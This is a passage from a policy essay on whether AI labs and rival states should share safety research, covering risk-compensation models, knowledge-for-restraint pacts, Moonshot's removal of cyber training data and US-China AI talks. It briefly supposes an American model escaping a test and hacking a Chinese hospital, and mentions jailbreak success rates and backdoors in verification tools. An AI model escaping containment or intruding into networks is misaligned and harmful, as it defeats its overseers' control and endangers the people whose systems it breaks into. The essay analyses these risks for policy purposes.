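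People also carry knowledge when they change jobs. Employees who take no documents can still remember which of ten approaches worked, so their next employer doesn't have to try the other nine. California, where many American AI companies are based, does not enforce most noncompete agreements. A former OpenAI employee quoted in the post on closed-door research said that breakthroughs tend to spread informally, which may help laboratories in the same city.

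A rival can also copy some of a model's abilities by asking it many questions and training another model on the answers. In 2023, Stanford researchers did this for less than $600 by training a small model, Alpaca, on 52,000 examples from one of OpenAI's models. Alpaca learned to follow instructions in a similar way, but it did not gain all the larger model's knowledge, and the answers did not reveal how OpenAI had trained the larger model. This kind of copying becomes possible once outsiders can use a model, so a company can delay it by keeping the model internal, or make it harder by limiting what the model will answer.

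Keeping a subject secret can itself reveal that it matters. American and British physicists agreed in 1940 to stop publishing on nuclear fission. The Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that the subject had vanished from foreign journals and wrote to Stalin, urging him to build an atomic bomb. A company that suddenly stops publishing on one topic might alert its rivals in the same way. Withholding a wider range of work gives away less, but it also hides more research that would have been safe to share.

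### The same discovery twice

In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a central assumption in computer science. Under the hypothesis, the time needed to solve the hardest cases of 3-SAT grows exponentially with the number of variables. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether a list of logical conditions can all be true at once. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* reports that an internal Claude model found the core of a faster method on 16 October without human input. OpenAI released its refutation on 26 October. If Anthropic had tried to keep the method secret, it would have had the only known refutation for at most ten days.

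The computer scientist Lance Fortnow wrote in *The Exponential Time Refutation* that other researchers posted simpler proofs within days of OpenAI's release. This shows how quickly a published result can spread and be improved, though these researchers had a proof to work from and did not rediscover the result independently.

The ten-day gap is probably unusually short, because the problem was famous, both companies had very strong models, and a computer could check whether a proof was correct. An unusual idea about alignment might remain unknown for years because few people would think to look for it and no quick test would confirm it. Soares made a similar point about capabilities research: if a mainstream researcher withholds an idea, somebody else will probably have it within months or years, but an unconventional idea could bring AGI forward by much more if it works. The ideas that are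 easiest to keep secret may therefore be the ones whose publication could do the most good or harm.

### The cryptography disclosure

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The researchers found them in the preceding months while testing unreleased models. The companies told the US government first and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They have not published their methods, the affected algorithms or the exact dates of the discoveries, or said whether they found the same weaknesses.

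They did publish the advice that other people needed, which was to switch to newer "post-quantum" standards. These are designed to resist attacks by quantum computers, and they use different mathematics that does not have these weaknesses. Banks and software companies can switch without knowing how the attack works. The companies said the public faced no immediate threat, but they moved up their own switch by several years, to the first half of 2027. They also restricted access to the findings and began strengthening safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop similar attacks.

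*AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* (Zvi, 2026) describes rumours before the announcement that AI companies were withholding discoveries that could weaken encryption. Some of these rumours seem to have come from a misreading of the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who had predicted that companies were hiding major results.

According to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026), official warnings then added to the confusion. On 2 December the National Security Agency urged a faster switch, citing private disclosures from AI companies, and eight large technology companies supported it. The same day, the agency and other government offices said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies fell sharply as investors tried to work out how serious the problem was. By then it was public knowledge that the companies had found something,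 though they had kept the method secret.

In the same week, Anthropic published a theoretical attack on post-quantum encryption that its unreleased models had found. Independent cryptographers judged it impractical. Anthropic could make opposite decisions about the two findings because publishing the theoretical attack lets experts test the standards that everyone is now supposed to adopt, while publishing a practical attack on existing systems would mostly help attackers until people had switched to the new standards.

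Many alignment findings are harder to divide this way. A warning about a flawed training method is useful by itself, because developers can stop using the method. But developers can't use a new technique for making models honest unless they know how it works. If the technique also improves reasoning, a company cannot share the safety benefit without sharing the capability gain.

The cryptographic discoveries have to stay secret until the people who rely on the old methods have replaced them. Two companies have already made such discoveries separately, and a third could follow. If the best open-weight models stay about six months behind the leading public ones, outsiders might have models that could find the same weaknesses in the second half of 2027, or later if the unreleased models were far ahead of the public ones. That would leave little time for organisations that switch more slowly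 than Anthropic and OpenAI. Switching also can't protect messages that someone has already intercepted and stored, so publishing the method could expose them even after the switch.

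## What a rival does with safety knowledge

Suppose a leader gives a laggard a training method that makes AI less likely to escape its developer's control without making it more capable. The laggard will have fewer accidents, which helps the leader too, because a serious accident could harm everyone. But the laggard might also feel safe enough to move faster, and if it has harmful aims, its AI will carry them out more reliably.

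### Spending safety on speed

A driver with better brakes may follow the car in front more closely. Researchers call this risk compensation. To see how it could affect an AI race, suppose that a laggard's chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year is:

speed × risk per unit of progress

If the laggard makes one unit of progress a year and each unit carries a 4% risk, the yearly risk is 4%. The shared method halves the risk per unit, so the yearly risk falls to 2% if the laggard keeps its old pace. At one and a half times that pace, the yearly risk is 3% and half the gain is lost. At twice the pace it is back to 4%, and at any higher pace it is higher than before the method was shared. A method that removed 90% of the risk would help unless the laggard went at least ten times as fast, but an 11% increase in speed would cancel one that removed only 10%.

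A smaller speedup cancels the gain if haste makes each step more dangerous. If the risk per step rises in proportion to speed, going 41% faster cancels the halving.

Yearly risk can also be misleading, because a faster laggard reaches a given level of capability sooner. If getting there takes ten units of progress, and going faster doesn't make each unit riskier, the total risk falls from about 34% to 18% regardless of speed. The laggard's extra speed is then harmful because everyone else has less time to prepare and the leader may speed up to stay ahead.

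How much the laggard speeds up depends on what speed is worth to it. If every doubling of speed is worth the same, its best response to a halved risk is to double its speed, which cancels the whole reduction in yearly risk. If each doubling is worth less than the one before, it speeds up by less and some of the reduction remains, as most of it did in Gan's model.

### When a safer technology causes more disasters

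*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models a case in which risk compensation more than cancels the gain. Two states compete for a decisive military or political advantage. Each has a level of knowledge from 1 to 3 and some chance of moving up a level in each round. A state can wait or deploy the most powerful version of the technology it knows how to build. A state at level 2 can also deploy a weaker version that it understands better. The powerful version is more likely to win the race and more likely to cause a disaster that ruins both states. A state at level 3 has mastered the technology and can win without risk.

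A disaster lowers each state's payoff by 1, and losing the race lowers it by e, the enmity between the states. Enmity is always below 1 here, so both states would rather lose the race than suffer a disaster.

In the paper's main example, the leader is at level 2 and the laggard at level 1. Each has a 25% chance of moving up a level in each round, and the leader's weaker version carries a 5% risk of disaster each time it is in use. With these values, the model gives the following chances that the race ends in disaster:

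| Risk each time a state deploys its most powerful version | Enmity of 0.3 | Enmity of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 4% | 27% |
| 19% | 10% | 20% |
| 15% | 16% | 16% |
| 6% | 6% | 6% |

When enmity is low, making the powerful version safer can make the race much more dangerous. If that version carries a 25% risk of disaster, both states wait, and if the laggard catches up, they use only the weaker version. If the risk is 15%, both immediately deploy the most powerful version they have, and the overall chance of disaster is four times as high. Even at 6%, the race is more dangerous than it was at 25%.

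When enmity is high, both states are already willing to take the 25% risk, so every improvement in safety helps. Risk compensation is a problem only when fear of an accident is restraining a state. That fear does little to restrain a reckless rival, or one that wrongly believes its AI is already safe. This supports Karnofsky's view that safety techniques should reach incautious developers too. It also suggests that sharing evidence of danger is safer than sharing a partial fix, because the evidence gives a rival a reason to wait.

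Stafford and colleagues use autonomous weapons as an example. Major military powers have avoided fielding fully autonomous robotic weapons, partly for fear that they would kill civilians or escalate a crisis by mistake. A modest safety improvement might persuade governments to deploy these weapons while the remaining risk was still large. They suggest that researchers should sometimes delay sharing such results until they can reduce the risk substantially, or work on making a less powerful version safer so that states choose it instead. However, other researchers may need the partial results to finish the work.

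The model also shows when catching up makes a laggard less dangerous. A laggard that is far behind gives up, and one that has drawn level can compete with a version it understands well. A laggard in between is dangerous because its technology is just good enough to win if it cuts corners. Its temptation to do so depends on enmity multiplied by the chance that its weaker technology would work. If both are high, the risk falls when the laggard draws level. If either is low, the laggard was waiting anyway, and catching up gives it a reason to stop waiting. Sharing the same knowledge might therefore calm a race if the laggard is hostile and capable, but start one if the laggard is weak.

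Both results held when the researchers allowed for more than two states or for some risk in the final stage. But the results depend on each state knowing the risks. AI developers are much less certain how likely their models are to cause a disaster, so the percentages only illustrate how states might react.

### Obedient AI and hostile governments

A model can be well aligned with a developer that intends harm. CAISI has compared Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking with other models on a "CCP alignment score", which measures how closely a model's answers follow the positions of the Chinese Communist Party. A model could score highly on this measure and be well aligned by its developer's standards.

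The larger worry is that sharing better alignment methods with a hostile state would help it repress its people or start a war. A government needs soldiers, police and officials to do either, and some of them may refuse. AI systems that reliably followed orders would remove that obstacle.

Whether sharing is still worthwhile depends on how the harm from obedient AI compares with the harm from AI that nobody controls. Suppose a rival's AI has a 20% chance of escaping control, which would cost the world 100. If it stays under control, the rival uses it in ways that cost the world 30. The expected loss is:

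0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 30 = 44

If a shared method halves the chance of escape, the expected loss falls to 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 30 = 37. Sharing helps whenever a rival with obedient AI would do less damage than AI out of control. Someone who thinks the two would be equally bad gains nothing by sharing, and someone who thinks the rival's victory would be worse should refuse to share.

The calculation assumes that the rival will deploy its AI either way. If the rival would otherwise have kept an unreliable system out of use, the method raises the expected loss from 0 to 37. A rival may hold back a weapon that its commanders don't trust, but it is less likely to hold back general-purpose AI, which companies and governments already use despite its faults. Governments also have strong reasons to develop their own control methods, so withholding one may only delay them. And a government that can control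 its AI is at least able to keep an agreement about how to use it.

### Trading knowledge for restraint

A leader could ask for something in return for its knowledge. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) worked out when a laggard would give up a dangerous line of research in exchange for some of the leader's discoveries. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries use civilian nuclear technology and checks that they are not building bombs.

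In their model, two states can do AI research in each round. Research costs money. It sometimes produces a discovery and sometimes causes a failure that hurts both states. A discovery is useful in itself, especially while the rival lacks it. Any discovery might also turn out to be transformative AI, which ends the race, rewards the winner and imposes a lasting cost on the loser. The pact works as follows:

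1. The leader continues its research and the laggard stops.
2. Whenever the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard an older one. If the leader has 12 discoveries and the laggard has 10, the leader finds its 13th and hands over the 11th. The gap remains two.
3. If the new discovery is transformative AI, the leader keeps it.
4. If the leader fails to share, or the laggard does any research, the pact ends and both return to racing.

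The leader is guaranteed to reach transformative AI first, and the laggard gets a growing stock of knowledge without paying for research. Both suffer fewer failures because only the leader experiments and the laggard receives only what the leader has already tested. Some of the shared knowledge is about how to operate a technology safely, but most of it is capability information that Karnofsky would keep secret.

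The pact needs no outside enforcement, because each side loses something by breaking it. If the leader stops sharing, the laggard resumes racing, as far behind as it was when the pact began. If the laggard cheats, it loses access to all future discoveries.

This balance disappears if the leader pays the laggard to stop researching but shares nothing. The leader keeps making discoveries, so the gap grows and the laggard's threat to resume racing weakens. Suppose a laggard ten discoveries behind cannot catch up. Once the gap reaches ten, the leader can stop paying. The laggard knows this, so it will resume racing when the gap is nine, while it still has a chance. The leader expects this, so it will stop paying at eight. The same reasoning applies at each smaller gap, so neither side agrees to the deal in the first place. A single large payment is no better, because the laggard can take the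 money and race anyway.

Payments can still work if discoveries are rare, because the laggard can then expect many payments before it falls too far behind to catch up. They fail when discoveries are frequent and transformative AI is far away. An agreement to share knowledge can still hold in those conditions because it keeps the gap from growing.

### Neither too close nor too far

The pact often works only if the gap between the leader and the laggard is the right size. In one of the paper's numerical examples, the laggard must be exactly two discoveries behind. A laggard one discovery behind would rather race, because it has a good chance of winning. If the laggard is three or more behind, the leader would rather race, because it will probably win without giving anything away.

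Higher stakes can make the pact easier to reach. In the same example, losing the race carries a penalty of 4 per round. If the penalty were only 1, the pact would fail however large or small the gap between leader and laggard. The laggard would accept it at any gap, but the leader would have too little to fear from losing to share its discoveries.

Whether the states race also depends on how much ordinary discoveries are worth. When they are worth little, a laggard that is far behind gives up even without a pact. When they are worth a great deal, both states race however large the gap, because the laggard wants to make its own discoveries and the leader wants to keep its discoveries to itself.

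Stafford and Trager also tested versions of their model in which one side could not see what the other was doing. A laggard that researches in secret cannot openly use what it finds, and an accident would expose the research. For some parameter values, this is enough to deter cheating. If the leader can hide its discoveries, the two sides can agree that the leader will share one after a fixed number of rounds. Bad luck may break this deal, because a leader that goes a long time without a discovery eventually has nothing left to share, and the laggard cannot tell this from cheating.

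### Do the gaps of 2026 fit?

Anthropic and OpenAI are probably too close for such a pact, since neither has a reason to leave the most valuable research to a rival that is about a month away. American and Chinese developers are better candidates. China is close enough to worry the United States, but most estimates put its best open-weight models several months behind.

But the gap seems to be shrinking. The Decoder reported in *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* that the British government's AI Security Institute put open models four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten at the start of 2025. Before Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July 2026, analysts had not expected China to produce a model as powerful as Anthropic's Fable until early 2027, Fortune reported in *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026). Moonshot AI acknowledged in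 *Kimi K3* (2026) that the model still trailed Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol overall. A rival that expects to catch up has little reason to accept a pact that freezes the gap.

China may also be able to get much of the knowledge without giving anything in return. American laboratories publish some of their research, and rivals can learn from a model's answers. Michael Kratsios, the American president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on Fable's best outputs, according to The Decoder. Whether or not he is right, a leader has less to offer in a trade if it cannot keep rivals from getting its discoveries.

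Ordinary AI is also very valuable, which in the model can make a pact impossible whatever the size of the gap. A narrower deal might avoid this. The laggard could keep building commercial models and give up only research on recursive self-improvement, much as countries without nuclear weapons can still run nuclear power stations. Compliance would be difficult to check, because both kinds of AI research use the same chips and many of the same people. The leader would also still have to persuade the laggard to accept second place in what may be the most powerful technology ever built.

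### What nuclear powers shared

The closest precedent is the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. By the end of 1966, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed that it should ban the transfer of nuclear weapons technology to countries without the bomb. Many of those countries objected to a permanent division between nuclear haves and have-nots, so the superpowers revised the draft, and the final version promised access to civilian nuclear technology. In 1963 President Kennedy had warned of a vast increase in the number of nuclear states within a decade. About 40 countries have since become able to build nuclear weapons, but only nine have them.

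Stafford and Trager see this as an example of the right gap. Several countries were close enough to a bomb that the superpowers needed their agreement, but far enough away that civilian help was worth having. American security guarantees also discouraged allies from building weapons, so the low number of nuclear states is weaker evidence that the treaty worked than it appears. Some studies have found that countries receiving civilian nuclear help were more likely to pursue the bomb, although joining the treaty made them less likely to start a weapons programme. India made the plutonium for its first nuclear explosion, in 1974, in a research reactor supplied by Canada. Suppliers then began to demand stronger commitments in return for help.

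The treaty traded civilian technology for restraint, but the United States has also considered giving rivals technology that makes the weapons themselves safer. One example is the permissive action link, a lock that stops anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without a secret code. *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, examines when the United States shared such technology. In the early 1960s American officials told the Soviet Union, their main enemy, about the locks. In the 1990s the two countries' weapons laboratories worked together to protect Russian warheads and nuclear material. But the United States withheld the locks from China in the 1990s and from Pakistan after 2001.

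Hostility alone doesn't explain this record, because the Soviet Union was a greater threat than Pakistan. Ding argues that simple safety technologies can spread as ideas, while complex ones require long exchanges between experts who trust each other. The early locks were simple enough for Soviet engineers to design their own once they knew the principle. Later locks were built into a weapon's inner workings, so explaining them could reveal how American warheads worked or help the other country improve its own. American and Russian scientists had built enough trust for detailed work in the 1990s, but relations with Chinese and Pakistani scientists were weaker. The distrust was mutual, and Pakistani officials worried that American locks might contain a hidden switch for disabling their weapons.

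A permissive action link, a lock on a nuclear weapon, resembles alignment because it makes the weapon obey the government that owns it. American officials told the Soviet Union about the locks, which helped a hostile government control its arsenal. They evidently preferred Soviet missiles that only Moscow could launch to missiles that a rogue officer could launch too. The locks could also cause risk compensation. A country that stores its warheads in pieces for fear of theft might assemble them and move them closer to a border if it trusted the locks. That would matter more for Pakistan than for the Soviet Union, which already had large forces ready to launch.

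### Moonshot removes cyberattack data

In October 2026 the Chinese laboratory Moonshot accepted a loss of capability to make its Kimi K3.1 Pro model safer. It removed cyber-related material from the model's training data and practice tasks while keeping general coding skills (Baptista, 2026, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*). On the company's test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the model scored 81.0%, compared with 90.5% for a similar version trained without these restrictions. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, called the company's frank account of the reduction unusual for a product launch.

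Moonshot's sacrifice was real but fairly small. The previous model had scored 33% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*), so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the improvement it could have had. It had reasons of its own to be careful. A week earlier, China had proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating malware and restricting exports of AI tools for finding software vulnerabilities. Moonshot was also about to publish the model's weights, after which it could neither restrict access nor update the safeguards.

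No pact required Moonshot to do this, so the case is evidence against the assumption that Chinese developers will always take whatever capability they can get. It is not evidence that foreign safety research changed Moonshot's behaviour. Still, it gives an American company deciding whether to publish a similar safety method some reason to think a Chinese rival might use it, at least when doing so requires only a modest sacrifice.

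Risk compensation is possible here too. If Moonshot would otherwise have kept the weights private, removing the data led to the release of a model that is much better at hacking than its predecessor. If Moonshot would have published the weights anyway, the removal made the release safer. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can try to train the missing skills back in.

Baptista quoted Moonshot as aiming not to release open weights "that would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". That limit depends on what other developers' models can already do. If American companies keep building models that are better at hacking, Moonshot can release increasingly dangerous weights each year and still meet its aim.

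## Which safety research rival states can share

Moonshot's decision suggests that a Chinese developer might make good use of an American safety method, but sharing the method could still disadvantage the United States. How much depends on the kind of research. A shared definition of an AI accident reveals almost nothing, while a joint test of hacking skills could show each country which attacks the other knows about. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) compared four kinds of safety research by what rival states would risk if they worked on them together, in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*

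### What could go wrong

Rivals have worked together on sensitive technology before. In 1988, American and Soviet scientists measured explosions at each other's nuclear test sites to see whether they could verify compliance with testing limits. Under the Open Skies Treaty, member countries let one another fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over their territory. Such projects make sense when neither side can manage a danger alone, or when each might start a conflict by misjudging the other.

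Bucknall and colleagues identify four risks in doing the same for AI safety:

- Joint research could make AI more capable everywhere, because some safety methods, such as RLHF, also improve performance.
- It could help the rival catch up, either through the results or through the people and computers it gains access to.
- It could expose secrets about something other than AI. To estimate how much damage an AI hacker could do to a power grid, for example, researchers need to know the grid's weak points.
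- It could give a partner the chance to do harm, for instance by hiding a backdoor (a secret way to control or deceive a system) in software that both sides use.

### Tools for checking claims

Verification research produces tools that check a developer's claims about, for example, how much computing power it used to train a model or whether it used a particular dataset. The two countries would exchange designs for these tools and might let inspectors into their data centres. Each side is more likely to trust a tool it helped build.

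These tools are unlikely to make AI more capable, since knowing how to measure computing power does not help anyone use it better. The countries can also limit what a tool reveals. Open Skies aircraft may carry only approved sensors with a fixed resolution, so each country knows in advance how much the other will see.

Most of the possible leaks involve hardware. Designing a meter that works inside a chip may require detailed knowledge of the chip, and an inspector who comes to count chips will also see the building's security systems. A dishonest partner could build in a backdoor that lets it cheat while appearing to comply. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing verification tools in public and paying people who find flaws in them. They consider verification one of the two easier areas for cooperation.

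Formal verification is the attempt to prove mathematically that a system meets a specification. It needs more care than the rest because the attempt can reveal properties that the system's developers did not know about. In 2025, Bucknall and colleagues considered these methods far too undeveloped for language models.

### Shared rules

Protocols, or written procedures, are the other area where sharing is easier. They can cover what a developer should test before releasing a model, what counts as an AI incident, and whom to tell about one. The parties would exchange drafts, definitions and reviews of published evidence. Protocols mostly record what both sides already know, so sharing them gives a rival little new knowledge. It also gives no access to anybody's systems.

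China and the United States already have safety work to build on. In 2024 a think tank under China's industry ministry published voluntary safety commitments, which 17 companies signed in the first round. The same year, both countries were among the 30 that contributed to an interim scientific report on the safety of advanced AI.

Some protocols carry more risk. A common standard for protecting model weights must not reveal gaps in anyone's current security. Governments also use standards to help their own companies. World trade rules require countries to use international standards instead of domestic ones. Bucknall and colleagues describe Chinese organisations pushing standards through a United Nations agency, then using the trade rules to impose those standards on foreign companies in China. The researchers consider this kind of misuse exceptional.

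Protocols are low-risk partly because they contain little that is new. A laboratory that adopts a good incident standard does not learn how to make a model honest. Bucknall and colleagues compared the risks of cooperation but did not estimate its benefits, so the easiest area to share may not be the most useful.

### Shared computers and tests

Safety researchers also need infrastructure, meaning the computers and software on which they run experiments. Some of it, such as general software for testing models, is harmless to share because it reveals little about any country's secrets. The British government's AI Security Institute publishes a testing program called Inspect, and Singapore has a similar one called Project Moonshot (unrelated to the Chinese company Moonshot AI). An international network of safety institutes used both in a trial.

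A joint computing cluster would be riskier. Countries could pool money for one, as they did for the particle physics laboratory CERN, and use it for safety experiments too large for a university. But a partner could tamper with the machines or use them to train a dangerous model. Bucknall and colleagues note, however, that a country would find it hard to make secret progress on a system it shares with its rival. Countries could also use the cluster to test verification tools.

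To share evaluations, which measure what a model can do, the parties would exchange test questions, methods and results, and perhaps give each other access to models. Measuring a model does not improve it directly, but finding the most it can do requires elicitation techniques, which draw out its best performance. A rival can use the same techniques to get more from its own models, as developers did with the instruction to think step by step. Anyone who wants a model with a dangerous ability can also use a good test of that ability as a target.

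Whether rival states can safely share a test of an AI model depends heavily on what it tests for. A test of cyberattacks may reveal what its designers know about attacking networks, but a test for false or biased statements does not. Rivals could also study how to keep test questions out of training data, or test the software that monitors a model for bad behaviour rather than the model itself.

Bucknall and colleagues' assessments come out roughly as follows:

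| Area | Makes AI more capable everywhere | Helps the rival catch up | Exposes other secrets | Lets a partner do harm | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Unlikely in most cases | Avoidable if tools confirm only known facts | Possible, through chips and data centres | Backdoors that fake compliance | Easier |
| Protocols | Unlikely | Very little | Avoidable by leaving out security topics | No direct harm, but states may bend the rules | Easier |
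| Infrastructure | Possible, but probably a small effect | Possible, but hard to hide | Possible if it builds on national systems | Misuse of computers, tampering | Harder |
| Evaluations | Only indirectly | Possible, through elicitation techniques | Depends on the subject | Small for shared questions, larger for joint testing | Harder |

They do not advise against working on the harder areas, and parts of each are safe enough to share. But none of the four areas includes the training methods that make a model behave well. Two countries could agree on how to test for deception and how to check that the other had run the test, without either knowing how to train a model that would pass it.

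### Publishing every alignment method

The forum essay *Private Capabilities, Public Alignment* argues that states should share those training methods too. It argues that governments are taking over the race for AGI and should publish their alignment methods in full, including training code, evaluations and the results of attempts to make models misbehave, while keeping their capability research secret.

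The essay argues that an alignment method protects a country from its own AI but gives it no advantage over other countries, so a country that publishes one makes its rivals safer while giving up almost none of its own lead. The essay describes this as giving up one second of lead to move the doomsday clock back ten minutes, but offers no measurements to support that 600-to-1 ratio.

Under the proposal, outsiders would have to reproduce a developer's alignment results before deployment, developers would have to disclose alignment failures, and international inspectors would check compliance. The essay predicts that state agencies will resist these rules, so it relies on democratic institutions to force them to comply. That could work in the United States but not in China, where no independent legislature could compel the government to publish. Democracies might therefore publish while their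 main rival did not. The essay claims that publishing has no strategic downside, but one-sided publishing could help the rival if some of the methods also improve capabilities.

The essay also suggests that openness could reduce the danger of AI-enabled dictatorship. But a dictator could use the same published methods to build more obedient enforcers. Openness protects citizens mainly where courts, journalists and voters can act on what they learn, and a government can download the methods without facing any such check.

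### When the method is a training procedure

According to the essay, RLHF improves both alignment and capabilities, but methods lie on a spectrum, and interpretability tools, monitoring systems and evaluations help capabilities very little. For methods that improve both, a state could remove the details that matter for capabilities, or accept a small loss. Removing details conflicts with the essay's requirement that anyone be able to reproduce the results, and the essay acknowledges that some reproducibility would be lost.

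A state could partly separate safety research from capabilities research in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Publishing RLHF work in full means publishing people's rankings of different answers, the code that trains a model to produce the answers they prefer, and tests of the result. The rankings and tests can be specific to safety, but a rival could use the same code to train a model to write better programs by replacing rankings of honest and dishonest answers with rankings of good and bad programs. A state could therefore publish the rankings and tests but keep the code secret.

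Whether sharing alignment data helps a rival depends on what the rival already knows. When OpenAI first applied RLHF to language models, most other developers would have struggled to use its human rankings of model outputs without the code. RLHF is now common knowledge, so a developer could use a new set of rankings straight away and would gain little in general capability. Alignment data for a familiar training procedure is therefore fairly safe to share. If the advance is the procedure itself, a state cannot share the safety gain without also sharing the capability gain. It could wait until its rivals find the procedure themselves, but they would go without the safety benefit until then.

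The essay is also more confident about evaluations than Bucknall and colleagues, who rated them one of the harder areas. It is right about tests of whether a model lies to its users, but much less convincing about the results of attempts to get weapons advice out of a model, because publishing the successful attempts would show people how to get that advice. A policy of publishing all alignment methods needs exceptions for dangerous subjects as well as for new training procedures.

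### The argument for a longer lead

Some people would prioritize keeping the lead. Anthropic's *2028*, a policy paper from May 2026, argues that democracies must stay ahead of the Chinese Communist Party because the countries that build the most capable AI will shape the rules for using it. Like the forum essay, it warns of AI-enabled dictatorship, and it adds that a new military capability could reach the battlefield within weeks. If a Chinese laboratory had been first to build a model like Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which can find and combine software flaws on its own, the Chinese government could have used it to break into American infrastructure.

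Anthropic believes that Chinese laboratories have stayed close to American ones partly by smuggling chips, renting computers abroad and training on the answers of American models. China makes few advanced chips of its own. The paper cites an estimate that Huawei, China's leading chip designer, will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. If the United States closed the loopholes, Anthropic thinks democracies could have a lead of 12 to 24 months in AI capabilities by 2028.

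On this view, a country that helps its rival catch up loses time it will need. In the paper, Anthropic supports safety talks with Chinese experts but holds that they are most likely to succeed when the United States is far ahead. The company also has a commercial interest in restrictions on its Chinese competitors.

A leader with a longer lead loses a smaller share of it by sharing research. A method that saves the rival one month uses up about 17% of a six-month lead but only 4% of a 24-month lead. A longer lead also leaves more time for safety work, as in the Armstrong model. However, a leader that is far ahead has less reason to offer anything, and in Stafford and Trager's model of sharing in return for restraint, it often preferred to race. A 24-month lead might make China more eager to negotiate and the United States less so.

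The paper cites Chinese safety practices as another reason for concern. Only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025. CAISI found that one DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for American models. These figures are a reason not to want such developers to lead in AI, but they also suggest that better safeguards would improve Chinese models more than American ones.

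### How racing gets in the way

Anthropic warns that a close race between American and Chinese labs would push companies to release models with less testing and make governments reluctant to regulate them, and concludes that the United States should pull further ahead. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) concludes instead that the United States should avoid provoking a race.

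They see three dangers in racing to AGI. The United States might lose, the race might cause a war, or both countries might lose control of what they build. AI is harder to count than missiles, so each side might overestimate its chances and go to war. A government might also fear that its rival's AI would soon be able to find its submarines or shoot down its missiles, and decide to strike while it still could. Even if the fear were mistaken, it could make leaders quicker to attack in a crisis.

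Rendall and colleagues do not think China is yet committed to racing to superintelligence. If they are right, the United States could create the competitor it is trying to beat by racing, and would do better to put safety first, both on its own and with China. If China will go as fast as it can whatever the United States does, the United States would lose time and gain little by holding back. The disagreement is largely about how China would respond, which neither paper can settle.

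Competition over chips can also obstruct verification, which Bucknall and colleagues consider one of the easier areas for cooperation. If Anthropic is right that Chinese laboratories use smuggled chips, those laboratories have a strong reason to keep out inspectors who count chips. China may also suspect that American inspectors' findings will reach the officials who enforce export controls. Developing verification tools in public would avoid some of this distrust, but using them in inspections would still provoke it.

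Protocols, such as a shared definition of an incident, are less affected by the dispute. Agreeing on a definition does not shorten anyone's lead or require either side to trust the other with its chips. Someone who accepts Anthropic's whole argument could still support it.

### What scientists have shared

Scientists have cooperated more than governments. According to Bucknall and colleagues, China overtook Britain in 2017 as the most common source of foreign co-authors for American researchers, and has remained so since. But most American papers on AI safety have no foreign authors. Co-authors exchange methods, data and results in detail, but usually on work they intend to publish anyway.

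The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together Western and Chinese scientists, who issue joint statements about which dangers matter and what research to do. At a meeting in Venice, participants proposed cooperation on verification. Participants can discuss ideas that officials are not ready to endorse, without having to discuss unpublished models. But the scientists cannot commit their governments, and company employees may know things they are not free to discuss.

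### What the governments have agreed

The American and Chinese presidents first discussed AI at a meeting in 2023. Officials from both countries held talks on AI alone in Geneva in May 2024, and that November the presidents agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons.

On 20 September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese officials in New York and proposed a system for warning each other about AI incidents. He kept chip export controls out of the talks, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). Chinese President Xi Jinping then made a state visit to Washington, and by its end the two sides had agreed to set up the warning channel and a regular dialogue.

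The American and Chinese governments' accounts of their AI dialogue nearly match. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using the Trump administration's name for AI, while China's State Council called it an AI dialogue. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both statements, which say the dialogue is for exchanging views on risks and benefits. The next exchange is due "by November" in the American statement and "in November" in the Chinese one. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) also reported both the dialogue and the incident channel, so neither government announced something the other left out.

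On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the countries to use the dialogue to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in control of them, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Whether this is safe depends on how specific the officials are. They could share only a protocol, which covers when a developer must test a model and who checks the results, or they could also share elicitation techniques, which get a model to reveal its most dangerous abilities.

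The incident channel is for urgent warnings. Suppose an American model escapes from a test and breaks into the network of a Chinese hospital. China might mistake this for an American attack and prepare to retaliate. A warning could identify the affected systems and explain that the intrusion was an accident, without revealing how the model works. It would still give away some progress information, because China would learn that an American model could do this. China would also have to decide whether to believe the warning, since a government could describe a deliberate attack as an accident.

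A week after Bessent's speech, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Without an agreed definition of a serious incident, each government can decide that its own embarrassing accidents do not qualify. Bucknall and colleagues had suggested cooperating on such a definition and on rules for what to report and to whom.

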